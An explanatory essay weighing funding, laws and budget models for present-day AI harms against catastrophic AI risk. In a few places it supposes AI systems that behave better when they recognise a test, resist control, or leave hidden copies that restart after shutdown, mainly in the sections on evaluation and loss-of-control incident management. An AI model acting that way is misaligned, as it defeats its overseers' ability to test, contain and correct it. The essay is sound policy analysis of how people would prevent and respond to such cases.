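Humanity AI is the largest recent pledge to address present harms. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) announced that ten American foundations would spend $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, on areas including work, education, democracy and the arts. The first grants support public education, journalism and community groups, among other things, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI grants $18 million to advance people-centered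 AI*.

| Money | Amount | How the figure was drawn | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety funders, 2025 | About $570 million | Sum of Manifund's estimates | Catastrophic risk |
| AI safety funders, 2026 | About $1.85 billion | Sum of plans and estimates | Catastrophic risk |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Pledge by ten foundations | Present harms and public benefit |
| OpenAI's cyberdefence programme | $1 billion | Company pledge | Both |
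| Nvidia's support for British research on AI agents | $250 million over five years | Company's valuation of donated computing power | Both |

The gap between $1.85 billion and $100 million exaggerates the difference in funding. The larger figure comes from Manifund, which set out to list every important AI safety funder, while the smaller one covers a single initiative, Humanity AI, and excludes its members' other grants. Manifund's total also includes an expected $1 billion from Coefficient for catastrophic risks generally, and $100 million from Macroscopic that partly goes to other causes, such as animal welfare. Some grants appear twice because one funder passes money through another. However, Coefficient's public database omits some of its grants, which would lower the total.

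Many projects serve both aims. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme, for which Manifund expects $250 million in 2026, covers biological threats as well as AI's effects on young people. The foundation had not published its list of grants by November, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the total goes to each aim. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company will give operators of essential services AI tools, training and technical help. Better defences make a hospital safer from both ordinary ransom demands and attacks that disable a whole region.

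Analysts can get different totals for each cause from the same grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts 89 organisations backed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund into one or two causes each. If a $1 million grant goes to a group that studies both biased and dangerous models, an analyst could assign $500,000 to each cause or count the full $1 million under both. The second method shows how much money goes to groups working on each problem, but its totals add up to more than the amount granted.

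Government spending is even harder to sort. When an employment regulator investigates biased hiring software, it pays for the work from its ordinary budget, and the money is not recorded as spending on AI harm. The same is true of courts and consumer regulators. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is easy to label, but its fund of over £27 million includes contributions from governments, charities and companies, so adding those contributions to the fund's total would count the money twice. AI companies probably spend substantial amounts on their own safety staff, but they do not publish comparable totals.

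Charitable spending on both aims has grown. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, and Humanity AI pledged more than twice as much two years later. Money taken from catastrophic risk would not necessarily go to other AI problems. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient supports, so money cut from it might pay for malaria nets instead of audits of hiring software.

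### Laws with a death toll and laws without one

Some AI laws apply only to dangers above a certain size. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The law singles out frontier developers, whose models are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

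These companies must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act has a similar purpose. The version legislators passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but Governor Hochul signed it on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

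SB 53 excludes a lot of harm by requiring a catastrophe to come from a "single incident". If a chatbot's medical mistakes killed 100 people a year, one at a time, the deaths would never count. The laws on everyday uses have no such threshold and can apply when one person is harmed, such as a rejected applicant or a suicidal teenager.

| Law | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
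| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Large-scale harm from the most capable general models | Duties began in August 2025, and fines became possible in August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Uses such as hiring, credit and education | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
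| Illinois, HB 3773 | Discrimination by employers who use AI | Took effect in January 2026 |
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots, including their responses to suicidal users | Took effect in January 2026 |

The EU's rules for models with systemic risk fall between the two types. The EU presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers must test these models, protect them from theft, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The law sets no minimum death toll. The EU's code of practice names four risks that developers must consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation could include both a campaign that destabilises a country and a chatbot that persuades one isolated user to do something dangerous.

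The United States has no comparable federal law, but the government has begun to examine models before release. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days in advance. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the system is less voluntary than it sounds. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. *The Information* reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how much of the testing concerns disasters rather than ordinary misuse.

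The EU delayed its rules on hiring and credit while its rules on the most powerful models went ahead. The European Commission justified the delay mainly by pointing out that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and many businesses had complained about the cost. Because neither reason concerns extinction, the delay doesn't prove the distraction argument.

California's legislature passed both kinds of law, SB 53 and SB 243, in the same session, and Governor Newsom signed them two weeks apart in the autumn of 2025. A year earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on catastrophic risk, but signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. His objection is a version of Rose's doubt about high-risk strategies, that much of the danger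 may lie outside the group they target.

Supporters of both kinds of law also face the same opponents. The article that reported the British trial describes a $125 million political fund, aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that opposes strict AI regulation. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI laws. The freeze would have held back rules on both chatbots and frontier models.

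### Which conflicts are real?

Much of the rivalry between the camps comes from disagreement about the facts. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion will consider any conference on it a waste, while someone who puts it at one in ten will consider the conference overdue. Agreeing on the probability would settle most of that dispute, but other conflicts would remain even if everyone agreed about the risks.

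The two aims compete most obviously for expert staff. Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors, argues that the EU's AI Office has a mandate to enforce safety standards on the most capable models but lacks the capacity to do so. It is also asking donors to fund outside groups that could help, so it has a reason to stress the shortage. Still, the number of people who can test a frontier model well is limited, and a specialist who spends a month testing for cyberattack risks cannot spend that month testing for manipulation.

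Funders are also short of people who can judge which projects are good, and more money will not quickly produce them. Manifund's figures imply that about 140 people at the listed organisations work on AI safety funding, or one for every $13 million they expect to give in 2026. But the two fields need only some of the same people. For example, a virologist who checks whether a model can help design a virus would not otherwise be auditing loan decisions.

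Legislative time is scarce too, but some legislatures have more of it than others. California's legislature passed two major AI laws in one session. Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024. Its legislators could not agree on changes to the law during a short special session in August 2025, so they postponed its start by five months. If they had also been negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk that week, one of the two would probably have had to wait.

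A rule can also lower one risk and raise the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government orders chatbots to refuse detailed questions about viruses. A million people a year ask such questions for good medical reasons, and one in 10,000 of them dies for lack of an answer, or 100 people a year. To prevent as many deaths as it causes, the rule would have to lower the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people by at least 1 in 100,000. Exempting verified doctors and researchers would prevent some of the deaths the rule causes, but it would not help a patient without a doctor.

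Rules on open models, which anyone can download and modify, involve a harder choice. A ban on releasing the most capable models would make it more difficult for a terrorist to remove the safeguards. It would also make hospitals, small companies and independent auditors more dependent on a few developers, and the centralisation of power was the experts' second most common concern.

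## How could a budget be divided between the two?

Even if extreme scenarios account for most of the expected harm from AI, they should not automatically get all the money. A budget prevents the most harm when each dollar goes where it prevents the most additional harm. The first projects on any problem are usually the cheapest and most promising, so each extra dollar tends to prevent less harm as spending grows. At some point, the next million dollars may prevent more harm if it goes to the many small harms instead.

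### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A funder has 100 units of money. Spending x units on diffuse harms averts 100 × ln(1 + x/10) units of harm, and spending y units on tail scenarios averts 300 × ln(1 + y/10). The natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as its input grows, so both kinds of work have diminishing returns.

1. The marginal return is the slope of each curve, which is 100/(10 + x) for diffuse work and 300/(10 + y) for tail work.
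2. Before the funder spends anything, the returns are 10 and 30, so the first money should go to tail work.
3. The return on tail work falls to 10 once it has received 20 units. After that, both kinds of work should get money.
4. The best split makes the two returns equal. Setting 300/(10 + y) equal to 100/(10 + x), with x + y = 100, gives x = 20 and y = 80.

| Diffuse work / tail work | Diffuse harm averted | Tail harm averted | Total (illustrative) |
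|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| 50 / 50 | 179 | 538 | 717 |
| 20 / 80 | 110 | 659 | 769 |
| 0 / 100 | 0 | 719 | 719 |

Diffuse work gets a fifth of the money, even though 50 units of money spent on tail work avert three times as much harm as 50 spent on diffuse work. This is because the last 20 units of money avert 110 units of harm if spent on diffuse work, compared with 60 if spent on tail work.

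The best split depends heavily on the figure of 300. If it were 30, the best split would give about 82% of the budget to work on diffuse harms and 18% to work on extreme scenarios. Funders would need to know the figure to within a factor of ten, but estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by more than that.

### When the return is itself a guess

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the figure is 30 and a 10% chance that it is 2,730. The average is still 300, so a funder who maximises expected value would again choose 20 to 80. If the figure is 30, that split would avert only 176 units of harm, compared with 253 for a split of 82 to 18. It does better only if the figure is 2,730, when it would avert about 6,100 units instead of 3,000.

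Some people would reject this gamble because they are averse to ambiguity, meaning they prefer known odds to unknown ones. They would rather bet on an urn that holds 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. They might accept the 10% if it came from a long record of similar cases, but not if it was somebody's guess. The best split depends heavily on that guess. It is 66 to 34 if the chance of the high figure is 1%, and 8 to 92 if the chance is 20%.

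Others would apply a worst-case rule and choose the split that gives the best result if things turn out badly. This rule can favour work on either extreme scenarios or diffuse harms, depending on what is uncertain. If the size of the extreme danger is settled and the doubt is whether money can reduce it, the worst case is that spending on it achieves little, so the rule can favour work on diffuse harms. If the doubt is about the size of the danger, the worst case is that it is large, so the rule can favour work to prevent it.

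| Rule | Diffuse work / tail work (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | 20 / 80 |
| Prepare for the worst case, in which tail work achieves little | 82 / 18 |
| Prepare for the worst case, in which the danger is large | 0 / 100 |
| Keep the largest possible regret as small as possible | 7 / 93 |

Regret here means how much more harm the best split, judged in hindsight, would have averted than the chosen one. Caution alone doesn't settle how to divide the budget, because cautious people can disagree about what to guard against.

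A government could instead look for measures that do well under many rules. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried this for severe AI crises. They wrote scenarios involving biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and concentration of power, chosen to differ as much as possible, and rated what a government would need to be able to do in each. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most rules. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright. Under it, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing AI systems already in use came first with 32%.

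In this small pilot, the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and does not hold strongly to the ranking. The team also compared ways to handle extreme crises, so the results do not show how much money should go to reducing everyday harms.

The pilot also gives reason to doubt the smooth curves in the example above. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a gap in any one of them would make the response fail. A government that paid for 11 of the 12 might get nothing. For work like this, a small budget could be worse than a full budget or no budget at all.

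### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a project is worth funding if its benefit exceeds its cost. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that this rule can give the wrong answer when society faces several catastrophes and each would be very expensive to avert.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve people's consumption at a future date. People would give up to 40% of their consumption, now and at that date, to avert one catastrophe. They would give up only 60% to avert both, because each sacrifice hurts more as they become poorer. If averting each catastrophe costs 35%, each project passes a cost-benefit test when considered alone, because people would give up more than it costs. But once people have paid for the first, they would give up only 33% of what remains to avert the second, so the best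 policy is to avert one catastrophe and accept the other.

Choosing the best project first and then adding others can also fail. Martin and Pindyck convert each project's benefit, B, and cost, K, into changes in well-being. The best set of projects is the one with the highest score:

score = (1 + the sum of the benefits) / (the product of 1 + K for each project)

When a policy averts several catastrophes, the benefits add but the costs multiply. In another example, averting catastrophe A has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, while averting B and averting C each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25.

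| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| B only | 1.28 |
| A only | 1.33 |
| A, B and C | 1.37 |
| B and C | 1.41 |

A is the best single project, but the best combination leaves it out.

Many small catastrophes can crowd out a large one in the same way. Suppose there are dozens of small ones, and averting each costs 0.5% of consumption and is worth 1%. A programme against a large catastrophe that costs 5% of consumption would then have to be worth about 8.7% to deserve funding, under one of Martin and Pindyck's assumptions about how much a loss hurts people as they become poorer. Without the small catastrophes, it would only have to be worth more than 5%.

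Martin and Pindyck also made rough estimates for seven real dangers, including pandemics, climate change and nuclear terrorism but not AI. Averting any one of the seven on its own was worth more than it cost, but averting all of them was not the best policy. Under one assumption about how much losses hurt, society should avert five, leaving out earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. Under another, it should avert four, including the climate catastrophe. They describe many of their figures as speculative.

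These results matter only when the total cost is a noticeable share of the economy. Current spending on AI risk is far below that level, so the ordinary test is a good approximation for most AI projects. It would be a poor approximation for a programme costing 8% or 16% of GDP, as in Jones's model.

When one policy averts two catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck treat them as a single catastrophe with a single cost. If one policy averted both B and C at the cost of averting only one of them, the score would rise from 1.41 to 1.76.

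### Measures that separate budgets would miss

A measure that reduces both diffuse harms and disasters can be worth funding even if it is not the best choice for either. In the first example, the last unit of money averts about 3.3 units of harm whether it is spent on diffuse harms or on disasters. Suppose another measure averts 2 units of each kind of harm per unit of money. A funder concerned with only one kind would reject it, but it averts 4 units in total, more than either alternative.

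Incident reporting is a common candidate for spending that addresses both kinds of risk. If several hospitals report that a model gives the wrong dose of the same drug, its developer can correct the model for all of them. If a company reports that a test system was accidentally connected to the internet, others can check their own systems before a more dangerous model exploits the same mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that competing aircraft manufacturers already pool their accident data.

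A plane crash, however, is easier to recognise than most AI failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that existing schemes define incidents inconsistently and that robust monitoring and reporting are lacking. Reports also help prevent harm only if they reach someone who can act on them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends deciding in advance who has the authority to take disruptive steps, such as disabling an application.

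Independent evaluation can find faults that a developer misses or does not want to publish. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed very accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was relying partly on what doctors already knew.

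Outside evaluators could address disaster risk by checking whether a model has become dangerous enough to require the extra safeguards its developer has promised. Mengesha and colleagues report that developers set quite different thresholds for these safeguards and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one. The evidence for evaluation is stronger for everyday harms, because evaluators can compare a medical tool's predictions with what happened to patients. A disaster that has never occurred provides no outcomes for comparison, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

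### Security

Better computer security protects hospitals from criminals, and it can also limit what an out-of-control AI system could do and make a dangerous model harder to steal. But it does nothing about biased hiring software or bad medical advice, so it helps with both everyday harms and extreme scenarios only where the everyday ones involve an attacker.

Past responses to software attacks are encouraging. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and that companies responded with automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported faults. Programs that search for software faults on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

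The change was painful, though, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk because many of them are poorly defended. A small hospital may have no one to repair a fault that a large software company could fix in days.

### Making developers pay

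If developers have to pay for the harm their models cause, they have a reason to prevent it even when no regulator has foreseen it. Liability works best when a loss is large and its cause is clear. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport accidents, which are fairly easy to trace to a faulty product, with harm from social media, whose causes researchers still dispute. Many diffuse AI harms are more like those of social media. And if a chatbot's mistake costs each of a million people $20, few of them will go to court unless they can sue together.

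Liability has a different weakness with disasters. A company cannot pay more than it owns, insurers could not cover the rest, and after an existential catastrophe there would be nobody to sue. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts charge developers for this uninsurable risk after smaller accidents, while they can still pay. The charge would take the form of punitive damages, which are added to compensation for the victim's loss.

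Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model escapes its developer's control and causes $10 million of damage. If one in every 10,000 such escapes would cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, each escape carries $100 million of expected harm that nobody would otherwise pay for. A court would award that $100 million on top of the $10 million, giving developers a financial reason to prevent disasters as well as the small accidents that might precede them.

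The right payment depends on the one-in-10,000 ratio, but courts would have no record of disasters from which to calculate it. If the true ratio were one in a million, the right payment would be $1 million instead of $100 million. Some disasters might also happen without any smaller accident first. Large penalties could discourage incident reporting, because a company that expects to pay $100 million for an escape has a strong reason to hide it. A law could reduce the payment for companies that report promptly.

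### Planning for when prevention fails

Emergency planning may be the most neglected of these measures. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that work on loss of control focuses almost exclusively on preventing it, with very little on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. The paper divides the response into three stages:

1. Contain the system by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks or electricity.
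2. Remove the threat before restoring them, because hidden copies of the system could otherwise start again.
3. Repair the damage, including any that the shutdown caused.

Gruetzemacher recommends different methods for accidents and for AI systems that deliberately resist control. In an accident, such as trading systems driving each other out of control, automatic circuit-breakers could disconnect the systems, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If a system resisted control, officials would take increasingly drastic steps. The last would be to shut down power grids, which could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

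Backup supplies and equipment would therefore make officials more willing to order a shutdown in time. They would also help with ordinary failures. A hospital that can work for a day without its AI system is safer when a faulty update disables that system. But the evidence for these methods comes from stock exchanges, nuclear reactors and electricity grids, and nobody has tried them on an AI system that was out of control.

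*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that humanity survives one without permanent ruin. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% and one in ten catastrophes would be existential, so the existential risk is 0.2%. Halving either the chance of a catastrophe or the share that become existential would lower that risk to 0.1%, so the better purchase is whichever costs less. If funders have already paid for the cheapest prevention but hardly any response planning, the next dollar may achieve more in planning.

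*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes this argument while accepting that prevention still matters most for existential risk overall. Mengesha attributes the neglect of preparation to a problem much like Rose's prevention paradox. The benefits of preparation are spread over everyone, but only a few organisations have to slow down or keep spare capacity to provide it. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in particular scenarios, so that officials could find gaps and incompatible plans before a crisis.

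*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assesses countries partly on whether they have an emergency plan that covers AI, have held exercises since 2024 and review incidents. A country could do all of this and still prepare for the wrong emergency. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

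### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to deal with harm. The main alternative is to restrict who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open models. They give three arguments against relying on restriction:

- Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever harsher rules to keep dangerous abilities scarce.
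- If only a few companies can build advanced models, a flaw in one model can affect every product that uses it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.
- A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot know whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud without blocking the marketing.

Narayanan and Kapoor call many resilience measures "no regret" policies because these measures would help however AI develops. Examples include early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also favour open models and more competition, but acknowledge that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

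The writer Derek Thompson replied that AI differs from earlier technologies because it gains dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee, which could justify extraordinary restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that such restrictions tend to grow. Controls on nuclear weapons are at least partly enforceable because the weapons require enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

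Keeping a new model from attackers for even a few months can be useful. If hospitals need six months to repair a fault that the model can exploit, a three-month delay halves the time they are exposed. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, so the two approaches can work together.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* raises a more basic objection. It predicts that within two to ten years, AI will begin to improve itself in a loop that produces far more capable systems, which would overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about what AI cannot do. If that happened quickly, hospitals and power companies might not be able to repair their systems fast enough. Resilience also cannot reverse an extinction, although it might stop a smaller disaster from growing into one.

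Even a "no regret" policy costs money that could have gone elsewhere. Suppose one measure averts 2 units of harm however AI develops, and another that costs the same averts 10 units in half of the possible futures and none in the rest. The second averts 5 units on average, so a funder who chose only measures that always help would expect to prevent less harm.

Resilience also depends on many organisations doing their part, whereas a government can impose some restrictions with a single order. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is one reason the United States has invested so little in it. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.
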